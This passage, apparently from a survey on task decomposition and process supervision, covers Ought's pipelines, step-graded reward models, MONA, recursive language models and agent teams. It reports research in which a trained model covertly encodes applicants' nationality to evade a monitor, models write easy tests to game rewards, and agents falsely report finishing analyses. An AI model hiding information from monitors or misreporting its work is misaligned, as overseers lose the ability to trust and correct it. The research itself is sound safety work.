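4. It decides that one of the arms looks like a placebo.
5. It considers whether participants could tell which arm they were in, and answers yes. Because of that answer, the pipeline records "unclear".
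6. Separately, the model reads every paragraph of the paper by itself and judges whether it shows that the trial used a placebo. A fixed rule combines the replies. A single "no" settles the matter, otherwise a single "yes" does, and if there is neither, the result is "no". Here the result is "yes".
7. The pipeline combines "unclear" from the arms with "yes" from the paragraphs, and reports a placebo.

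This raised accuracy to 98%. But the answer in step 5 is hard to reconcile with the bottles being identical, and the same problem appeared throughout the traces. Whenever the model thought an arm looked like a placebo, it also found that participants might be able to tell, so the first five steps ended in "unclear". Nearly all the improvement came from reading each paragraph separately. The part of the pipeline that most resembled the researchers' own reasoning contributed almost nothing, which the accuracy figure alone could not show.

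The task was also easy. A program with no language model, which mainly looked for words like "open-label" and "placebo", scored 94%, or two trials fewer. But it scored only 10% on describing the placebo. Those details were often scattered through the paper, so Reppert and colleagues had the model collect several relevant paragraphs and answer from all of them.

### Results on three tasks

| Task | Test items | Before | After |
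|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The third row is the hardest part of a larger task, in which the pipeline also had to name the experiments in a paper (40% before, 70% after) and their arms (55% before, 86% after). The original version made 64 mistakes about adherence, meaning whether participants stuck to the treatment. In 51 of them, it chose the wrong paragraph and so reported that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. Accuracy rose to 77% when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs themselves, so they started by improving how the pipeline chose paragraphs.

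Their new method measured how readily the model would respond to a paragraph with the stock sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the model gives the sentence's t tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the paragraph's score is

s = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

and a low score suggests that the paragraph does contain an answer. Keeping all the low-scoring paragraphs brought accuracy to 61%. The traces then showed a fault in the answering step, which often left out details. It might report that patients had complied well and omit how many calories they took in. Adding a few answers written by experts to the prompt showed the model how much detail to give, and accuracy reached 70%.

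Other sensible repairs made some results worse. One step added context, in square brackets, that paragraphs had lost in splitting. It helped with naming experiments, but accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54%, because most of those paragraphs were already clear and the additions were confusing. With the successful repairs, the final pipeline made 40 mistakes instead of 64, but it reported adherence information that wasn't there 12 times, up from 6.

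The same method worked on QASPER, a set of questions about papers in a different field, with only the examples in the prompt changed. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about splitting, because on adherence and QASPER the final pipeline kept the original two steps, finding paragraphs and answering from them, and improved by doing each one better. Reppert and colleagues write that their decompositions helped mainly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Their model could take in only 4,096 tokens, fewer than many papers contain, and newer models don't have this limit.

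### A pipeline without a training loop

Amplification plainly influenced this work. One of the recipes cites the 2018 paper, and Reppert and colleagues credit Christiano's earlier writing for the idea of supervising a system's steps and thank him for his thoughts on decomposition. Their pipelines also have much of the structure of factored cognition. Many calls receive only a paragraph or two, and a person can read everything that passes between them.

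But nothing in the pipeline, including the language model, learned from its answers. Reppert and colleagues mention distillation only as future work, and as a way to make complicated pipelines cheaper to run rather than to give an overseer better helpers. Ought's pipelines could improve only when someone rewrote the program or another company released a better model.

The person's role is different too. Ought's programmers chose one way of splitting for a whole class of questions, whereas H splits each question as it comes. The pipeline then ran without human involvement, although the model made some of the choices.

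The developers also always had the correct answers. For the medical tasks, two contractors wrote an answer to each question, and an Ought employee checked and often substantially changed them. Developers looked for a faulty step once they knew the final answer was wrong. On the transit question, or any other task that people can't judge, they would have the same readable traces but wouldn't know which ones to inspect.

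### Elicit since 2023

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. An independent board that included Christiano decided to sell Ought's intellectual property to Elicit. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, which raised $9 million, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. The following month, Elicit named process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety. In January 2025, it still argued that reinforcement learning could improve language models but could not deliver safe intelligence in the long term.

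By then Elicit's fixed pipeline, which always searched for papers, screened them, extracted data and wrote a summary, was becoming a limitation. Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, described its replacement in a June 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. From about March 2025, the company rebuilt the product around agents, which are models that choose their own next steps. Elicit's agent now writes a workflow for each request in a small programming language that the company designed. The software runs the workflow exactly as written, so if it specifies a check on 10,000 documents, every document is checked.

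Stuhlmüller illustrated the need for this with a quick test. He told several AI agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and when he followed up, they responded that they hadn't done so. He blames training that rewards how the output looks. He considers it an open question how much of the solution is checking the process and how much is checking outputs better. Byun worries about too much structure as well as too little. She cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

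Elicit therefore still relies on explicit decomposition, but a language-model agent now does most of the splitting. Reppert and colleagues had expected this, and in one respect it brings Elicit closer to amplification, because the agent chooses a split to suit each request. However, the agent is neither a trusted person nor a model trained to imitate one. Running the workflow as written guarantees that a model is called on every document, but the model may still read some of them poorly.

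In August 2026 Elicit released its Research Agent, which lets users follow its reasoning as it works and check each sentence against a source. In a test of advice on drug-development decisions, the agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. Elicit designed the test itself, and the two systems differ in much more than how they split tasks, so the result can't show how much decomposition contributes.

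## Process supervision and its three meanings

The term "process supervision" has three meanings. When Elicit named it as one of its main contributions to AI safety in 2023, other researchers were already using the term differently. At Ought, it meant building a system from parts that people understand and judging each part by how well it does its own job. In research on mathematical reasoning, it means grading every step of a written solution. Some writers on AI safety use it for a rule that training rewards an action only for how good it looks to the overseer beforehand, never for what happens afterward. A developer can adopt any one of these without the others.

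### Judging each part by its own role

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained their version of process supervision in Ought's April 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a whole system to improve a single final measure. At the other, they divide the work into steps that people can understand, and supervise each step directly. For example, an AI that advises on business decisions could learn from the profits that followed past decisions, or it could learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools for examining them.

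Dividing a system into separate parts is not enough to make it process-supervised. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, consists of three neural networks. One of them seems to predict how the game will develop, but because training adjusts all three together to win games, its predictions need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising the process. The first is that tasks such as choosing a policy or forecasting decades ahead provide few or no outcomes to learn from, so people have to rely on good reasoning. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the modules, without having watched many similar telescopes do it. The second reason is safety. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy, and for a capable enough system, tampering with the sensors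 may be easier than doing what people want. A part that does only a limited amount of hidden computation, for a purpose people understand, also has less room to conceal information.

They worried that developers would always be tempted to give this up, because one "could almost always do better through end-to-end training" by any single measure. A team might start with meaningful parts, then adjust them all to raise an overall score. The score would improve, but people could no longer understand the parts separately. Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training.

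Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself, with one part rejecting any change that would blur another part's role. They conceded that this tendency was weaker than the one toward end-to-end training. One reader asked why operators under strong pressure to optimize the final result would include such a rule. The reader thought separate parts were more likely to survive because they are easy to reuse, as when many kinds of robot share one vision network. The objection is a good one, and DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning developed mainly through rewards for correct final answers, is an example of the pressure the reader described.

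The post says almost none of its ideas are new and gives most of the credit to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher. Seven months later, Uesato's team published an experiment on a narrower topic.

### Grading the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. It usually learns from steps that people have marked as right or wrong. An outcome reward model learns only from whether solutions reached the correct final answer.

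*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on the GSM8K word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. People read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels for the process reward model.

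The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

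For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
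| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The type of supervision made little difference to the final answers, but models that learned only from final answers, through the same loop as STaR, had much more faulty reasoning. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model was almost as good as the process reward model at preventing faulty reasoning. Its scores agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer.

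They warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in math faulty reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer. The figures for faulty reasoning are also rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 3.5% would fall to 0.5% if it included only mistakes that both raters found, and rise to 6.5% if it included mistakes that either rater found.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step grading. This OpenAI study used models based on GPT-4 and a set of much harder problems called MATH. Labelers graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and stopped grading a solution at its first wrong step. Most of the solutions were chosen because they had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, and so exposed its mistakes. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this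 way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, as in Ought's tutorial. Multiplying slightly favors short solutions and produces low scores, but the low scores matter less here because they are used only to rank solutions to the same problem.

In the version published in 2024, Lightman and colleagues report results for 500 test problems with 1,860 solutions each. The solution that the process reward model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

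The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained every small model on the same solutions. Step grading still did better than outcome labels, even when those labels counted a solution as correct only if the large model approved every step.

Lightman and colleagues think their results differ from those of Uesato's team mainly because of the number of labels. In their smaller experiments, a little step grading did about as well as a lot of outcome grading, and step grading did better than outcome grading as the labels increased. This explanation is plausible, although the problems in the two studies also differed in difficulty.

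Lightman and colleagues describe the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and here the method they considered safer also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) limits the claim to math and says it is unknown how far the results extend beyond it. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment shows that step grading helps to find right answers. Their claim that it is safer rests on argument, for which they cite Stuhlmüller and Byun, rather than on the experiment.

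The graders also had an easier job than an overseer would have on the transit question. Labelers in both studies knew the correct answers, and people could follow every step. Even so, the finished process reward model sometimes missed mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match afterward. The reward model accepted a solution that counted five favorable cases out of 30. The correct count is ten, because Bob's bag would hold two balls of the color Alice moved, and he could return either one.

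### Step graders in 2025 and 2026

Human labels for steps are expensive, and researchers have since found several substitutes. One common method has a model finish a solution several times from a given step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method that adds the final result to a step's own grade:

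combined grade = grade for the step + discounted final result

where the final result is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. With labels like these, a grade for a step is partly a grade for what came after it, so the line between process and outcome supervision is no longer clear. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that graders for AI agents also rely on eventual outcomes, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

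Newer graders often write out their reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one, without known correct answers, to explain its assessment of each step before judging it. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a small model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, with help from the proof language Lean. The reward depends on both the share of correct steps the grader accepts and the share of incorrect steps it catches, which discourages it from giving every step the same label. A grader trained on OpenAI's 2023 labels is one of the baselines.

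*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can still learn to exploit such graders, which is why DeepSeek had avoided them. "Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards" proposes replacing the graders, where possible, with fixed checks run by a program. These checks are harder to fool, but they work only for properties that someone can state exactly.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used "process-based supervision" for an idea he said came mainly from Christiano, though he also cited Stuhlmüller and Byun. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes at first misunderstood it, and worked out what Karnofsky meant only after a long exchange. He explained it in a 2023 post that now has the title *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. In his reconstruction, the system works as follows:

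1. The AI thinks in a closed environment, with no access to the internet or to people.
2. It proposes an action in the outside world, such as sending a particular email.
3. Usually the system carries out the action, and the AI goes on to think about the next one.
4. Occasionally the developers stop before the action happens, and an overseer judges how good the proposal looks. Training then adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous action.

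The AI can see what its earlier actions led to, but those results never count as rewards. If an AI acquires a little money or influence without anyone noticing, and does its task better as a result, ordinary training would reinforce the behavior, and the AI might then do it more often and more boldly. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version prevents this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested much the same idea at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training chooses the action at step i to maximize the sum of present and future rewards:

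rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA maximizes only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Training itself is short-sighted, and all the planning it rewards comes from the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues stress that grading every step is not enough for this. If later rewards still affect earlier steps, the model learns steps that look good to the grader and also set up a high score by means the grader doesn't notice.

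In one experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the constructed data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that, with ordinary training, the reward for the decision also affected how the model learned to rewrite applications.

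After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the model was passing the information on in a form the monitor did not detect. For a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, it wrote approvingly of a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

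The penalty did not cause the disguise. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. However, separate research from 2025 found that penalizing bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it.

A further test shows why the overseer must not look at results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that copy's success as the approval for the rewritten text. The model again learned to covertly include the nationality. Grading steps by how often a solution ends well would cause the same problem. Many of the newer process reward models grade steps this way, which breaks MONA's central rule.

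MONA does not prevent bad behavior that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think it is better to watch for such behavior and correct it.

### What the overseer cannot see or judge

Byrnes objects that even when an AI works through a series of written proposals, each proposal is the outcome of hidden thinking. In Karnofsky's version, an AI could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, then propose an email, and the overseer would judge only the email. Training would make the AI better at planning and at predicting what the overseer will approve. Byrnes thinks it would probably also come to care about events after the next audit, and might one day act on those preferences in a way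 nobody had seen in training. He thinks Ought's version may avoid some of this by limiting the hidden computation in each part, but he doubts that an AI with such limits could do much useful work.

He feels more strongly about the loss of capability. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. This may be an excellent idea, but the AI's only incentive is to make proposals that would pass an audit, whether or not the airplane flies. The overseer would have to recognize this proposal as better than thousands of similar ones, which might require knowing almost as much about the project as the AI does.

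Requests for information are especially hard to judge. An AI might ask to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards requests that sound useful to the overseer, whether or not they would help the AI. The method also rules out good actions whose reasons people can't understand. Byrnes and the MONA paper both cite Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake.

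There is some evidence against Byrnes's objection. In another MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, an ideally trained MONA model does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who has missed most of the airplane project can't provide such accurate approval, so the proof doesn't answer Byrnes's objection. AI help for the overseer would reduce the problem, though Byrnes doesn't expect it to disappear. He notes that process supervision may not make today's AI less capable, and may even make it more capable. He also notes that his argument assumes future systems will learn somewhat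 as human brains do, which may not be true of language models.

### Which version is closest to amplification

Ought's version of process supervision is the closest to amplification. It divides a task into small parts, each with its own purpose, and the system can treat the splitting as another task. The main difference is that Ought wants the parts to stay visible in the finished system, whereas amplification trains a model to answer without them.

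MONA has less of amplification's structure, because nobody has to split the task and the model doesn't learn to imitate a group. But rewards work the same way in both. The overseer's judgment replaces outside measures of success, and no action is rewarded for its later effects. This was also true of OpenAI's book summarizer when it was trained on each summary separately. Farquhar and colleagues trace this approach to Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents", which predates HCH.

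Step grading is the furthest from amplification because a single model can write the whole solution, and the grades can come from an answer key or Lean instead of a trusted person. Uesato and colleagues mention amplification as a possible aid to human graders. On tasks harder than school math, people may need this help to understand the steps at all.

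## Language models that delegate to other language models

Several recent systems resemble HCH, but with a language model instead of a person splitting each question and combining the replies. The model writes the sub-tasks while it works on the question, then delegates them to other model calls. In most earlier decomposition pipelines, a programmer chose the split in advance.

### A text the model never reads whole

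A language model normally receives its entire prompt at once. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, instead store a long text as a variable in a Python session, where the model can work on it by writing code. The system runs in a loop:

1. The main model, or root, sees the question and a short description of the stored text, such as its length.
2. It writes code to examine the text, for example by searching for a keyword. The code can also call a language model on any part of the text, with any instructions.
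3. The system runs the code and keeps the results in the Python session. The root sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
4. The root writes more code or gives its final answer.

The calls happen inside code, so a few lines can start thousands of them. Many other systems require the main model to write out each request separately, which limits how many it can make.

The stored text works like the pointers in Ought's account of HCH, which workers can pass on unread. An ordinary helper answers only once, as in weak HCH. The main experiments used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helpers, so the helpers weren't copies of the root.

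### One question and a thousand documents

One test question describes a fish and vegetable stew that a town celebrates every year, and asks who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth festival. The answer is somewhere in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5 can take in at once.

GPT-5 decided how to split the work. Its code searched the documents for words such as "dinengdeng" and "bagoong", apparently because it guessed that the dish was Filipino. The search led to one article, and GPT-5 called a helper to read it. The helper returned the name Maria Dalmacio.

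It then made two more calls to check. It gave one helper the article and asked for the year, the pageant, the winner's full name and whether this was the thirteenth celebration. The helper replied that Maria Camille Dalmacio had won Miss Agoo 2017. It gave the other helper only that reply and an instruction to leave out any middle name. GPT-5 combined the results and answered "Maria Dalmacio", which was correct. The whole run cost about eight cents.

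The two checking calls were well isolated, since neither included the question about the stew. But the helpers read only one of the 1,000 documents. The run relied mostly on a keyword search and GPT-5's knowledge of Filipino food, so it provides little evidence about whether hard thinking can be split up.

### How much the sub-calls add

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task. In two of them, the model has to sort a long list of trivia questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place or a number. It then answers a question about the totals in one task, and in the other lists every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions.

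| Score out of 100 | Questions about code | Questions about 1,000 documents | Totals from a list | Pairs from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| With code, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

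GPT-5 alone scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in its context window. Much of the improvement came from storing the text outside the model and searching it with code. Sub-calls mattered more on the lists, where every line needs a judgment that simple code can't make. Without sub-calls, models tended to classify the lines by keyword, which often fails. The pairs task gives the best evidence for deeper recursion, though it has only 20 questions.

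A weaker root model can use its helpers badly. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on the code questions without sub-calls and 56.0 with one level of them. On the totals task, its score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, because it and its helpers often made programming errors. In one run on the pairs task, it sorted the lines with its helpers' help and stored a finished list of pairs. It then redid the work several times and wrote out a wrong answer of its own instead of returning the stored list.

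Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on long reasoning problems made up of smaller problems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, and as the root of a recursive system it solved 50.6%. Detailed instructions for splitting the problems raised this to 65.6%. The instructions were to have a helper list the sub-problems, then to give each one to a separate call along with only the earlier answers it needed. A second call or a plausibility check had to confirm each answer before the root used it.

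This is close to factored cognition, and it worked very well on logic and chess. It was less successful on math, where GPT-5.2 alone solved 26.0% of the problems, the recursive system 5.6%, and the recursive system with instructions 32.0%. The best math score was 37.0%, which GPT-5.2 reached without helpers when its prompt included similar advice on splitting up problems. The test suits decomposition because its problems already consist of smaller ones. The researchers wrote the strategy for finding and using those parts, so the model didn't have to invent it.

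### Training a model to delegate

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as a root. They ran the much larger Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks, three times each, and discarded the runs that scored zero or ended after a single turn. The small model learned to imitate the root's decisions in about 1,000 of the remaining runs. Its scores on the four kinds of task in the table improved by a median of 28%, although the training tasks were unrelated to these.

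They also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce passages from a long text, with rewards based on a known answer. The training texts had two relevant passages and were up to 64,000 tokens long, but the model also improved on texts of up to a million tokens with eight relevant passages.

This is like training H' from the 2018 amplification experiments to split questions without training X to answer them directly. The trained models still need helpers, and answer keys determined which runs were worth learning from.

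*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes formally what each call in such a system sees. A function Π takes everything the system has written so far, x, and returns the part visible to the current call. It has to satisfy

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

which means that applying the function again reveals no further text. In a recursive model, Π returns only the current call's own working context. When a helper finishes, the call that started it receives the answer but not the reasoning. This keeps contexts short, but the root can't check how a helper reached its answer unless it asks for an explanation.

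### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied an extreme form of task decomposition to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Models that had to write out the whole solution themselves had failed beyond about six disks.

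Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes, then used the resulting position for the next move. It made at least three million calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and completed the puzzle without an error.

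Voting is also why they gave each call a single move. Let p be the chance of getting one move right, s the total number of moves, m the number of moves per call, k the required lead in votes, and c the cost of producing one move. The total cost is roughly

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one makes the whole task about 20,000 times as expensive. A call then rarely gets every move right, so it takes many more calls for the correct answer to build up a lead.

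The method works only if repeated calls don't keep making the same mistake. In a trial of 10,000 moves, the model tried each move twice and never got the same one wrong both times, but in the full run one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by throwing away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

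This result is impressive evidence of reliability, but the experiment is a poor test of factored cognition because every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle. The models never had to work out how to split it. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on them, with results they call promising.

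They also make a safety argument much like the one for factored cognition. A call that sees only one small step is easier to monitor and has less influence, and it would be harder for separate calls to work together toward something harmful. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or can be split only in ways nobody can find in practice.

### A planner with small followers

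Delegation can also make weak models more useful. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a program that directs many copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. In one task, the system must write an 18-word sentence whose fourth word is "Glasgow", eighth is "in" and eleventh is "and".

The program builds several drafts at once, adding one word at a time and inserting the required words in the right places. Each time it inserts a required word, it multiplies the draft's score by the small model's probability for that word. If "Glasgow" makes no sense after the first three words, the score drops sharply. The program discards weak drafts along the way and continues from copies of better ones.

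On sentence tasks like this, the system met all the requirements 81% of the time, compared with 4% for the small model alone and 24% for GPT-4o alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 95%. A model acting as judge also rated the system's sentences less coherent, giving them 5.7 out of 10, compared with 9.1 for GPT-4o's and 7.7 for o1's.

MIT EECS's *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* reports that the system cost 80.2% less than o1 and did well against it on practical tasks such as travel itineraries and shopping lists with a budget. In the paper, however, the system succeeded 42% of the time on a set of tasks that included these, compared with 82% for o1.

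The resemblance to HCH is limited because the followers continue drafts of the same text and never receive separate questions. However, Grand and colleagues suggest that one model could act as both planner and follower, and then learn from its own successful runs.

### Teams of research agents

The best-documented commercial example is the research feature in Anthropic's Claude. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each subagent searches in its own context window and reports back. The lead agent then decides whether to investigate further or write the report, and a final agent adds the citations.

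With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

The subagents needed good instructions. When the lead agent wrote only something as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This is the problem of poor interfaces that Wentworth saw in bureaucracies, and it appeared even though the agents had no conflicting interests. Anthropic reduced the problem by having the lead agent give each subagent a clear goal, an output format and limits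 on its task. It also wrote rules for how many subagents to use for a question, because early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple one.

Newer teams of models often let their members talk to one another. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a feature, available as a preview with the Gemini 4 Carbon model, in which agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while another agent checks their work. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) begins a series on training small models to work in such teams. The first part covers learning to communicate, with an example that takes about five hours on two processors and costs roughly $50. A shared message board may prevent duplicated work, but it removes the separation between workers that factored cognition requires.

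### Where these systems came from

None of these projects credits iterated amplification. Zhang and colleagues wanted models to handle longer texts, and they name reasoning models as their inspiration. They don't cite the amplification paper, HCH or Ought, but they do cite OpenAI's book summarizer as an example of a method for long texts that works on only one kind of task. Amplification directly inspired the summarizer, so this citation is a weak, indirect link.

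None of the million-step paper's 67 references is about amplification. Meyerson and colleagues compare their method to error correction in computing and to building software from many small services. Grand and colleagues build on probabilistic programming, which expresses uncertain reasoning as computer programs. Their senior author, Jacob Andreas, also led the 2015 work on neural module networks, so their system has roots in the separate line of research on question answering.

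Anthropic's case is slightly different because people at the company knew of amplification. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 paper on the idea. But the engineers' stated reasons for the design were the need for more context, more computation and faster results, and they didn't mention amplification.

### One model with the same budget

Anthropic found that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% improvement may therefore come largely from using more tokens, and a single agent that used as many might achieve much of the same improvement. Anthropic also advises against multi-agent systems for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, which it says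 include most coding tasks.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares the two with equal budgets for reasoning tokens. Across several families of models, a single agent did as well as a team or better on questions that require combining several facts. The paper explains this with a standard result called the data processing inequality:

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C)

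Here A is the correct answer, C is the full context, M is what the helpers pass on, and I measures how much information one variable contains about another. If the helpers work only from C, their messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does, and may contain less.

The inequality concerns what information is available, not how well a model uses it. A team of models can still outperform a single model when a text is so long or cluttered that the single model uses it badly, which fits the success of recursive language models on long lists. A team can also do better by using extra computation that is left out of the comparison.

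Some evidence favors teams even when computation is equal. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) reports on teams that learned how to organize their discussions from a few dozen practice problems. They averaged 66.7% on five math and physics tests, compared with 58.7% for their best member given the same computation. Always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%. However, these agents read, challenged and repaired one another's reasoning, so their success supports discussion more than splitting a task among workers who can't see one another's work.

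Zou also found that teams gained most on tasks where members could tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Across eight tests, the correlation between a team's gain and its members' ability to tell the difference was 0.90. The sample is small, but the result supports Wentworth's argument that extra helpers are of little use to someone who can't recognize a good answer. If it holds more widely, teams will help least on questions where good answers are hard to recognize, such as the choice between two transit designs.

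## Which safety features the language-model systems kept

None of the language-model systems has all seven features that Christiano's safety argument relies on. The book summarizer comes closest, and reasoning models trained on final answers have almost none. In the table below, "altered" means a system has something that serves part of the feature's purpose. The column on reasoning models describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

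| Feature | Book summarizer | Ought's pipelines | Step-graded models | Outcome-trained reasoning models | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment at every node | Altered: people judged a sample of nodes | Altered: people designed the steps | Altered: people graded steps for training | Absent | Absent |
| Restricted inputs | Altered: short but unchecked | Altered: short but unchecked | Absent | Absent | Altered: separate but unchecked |
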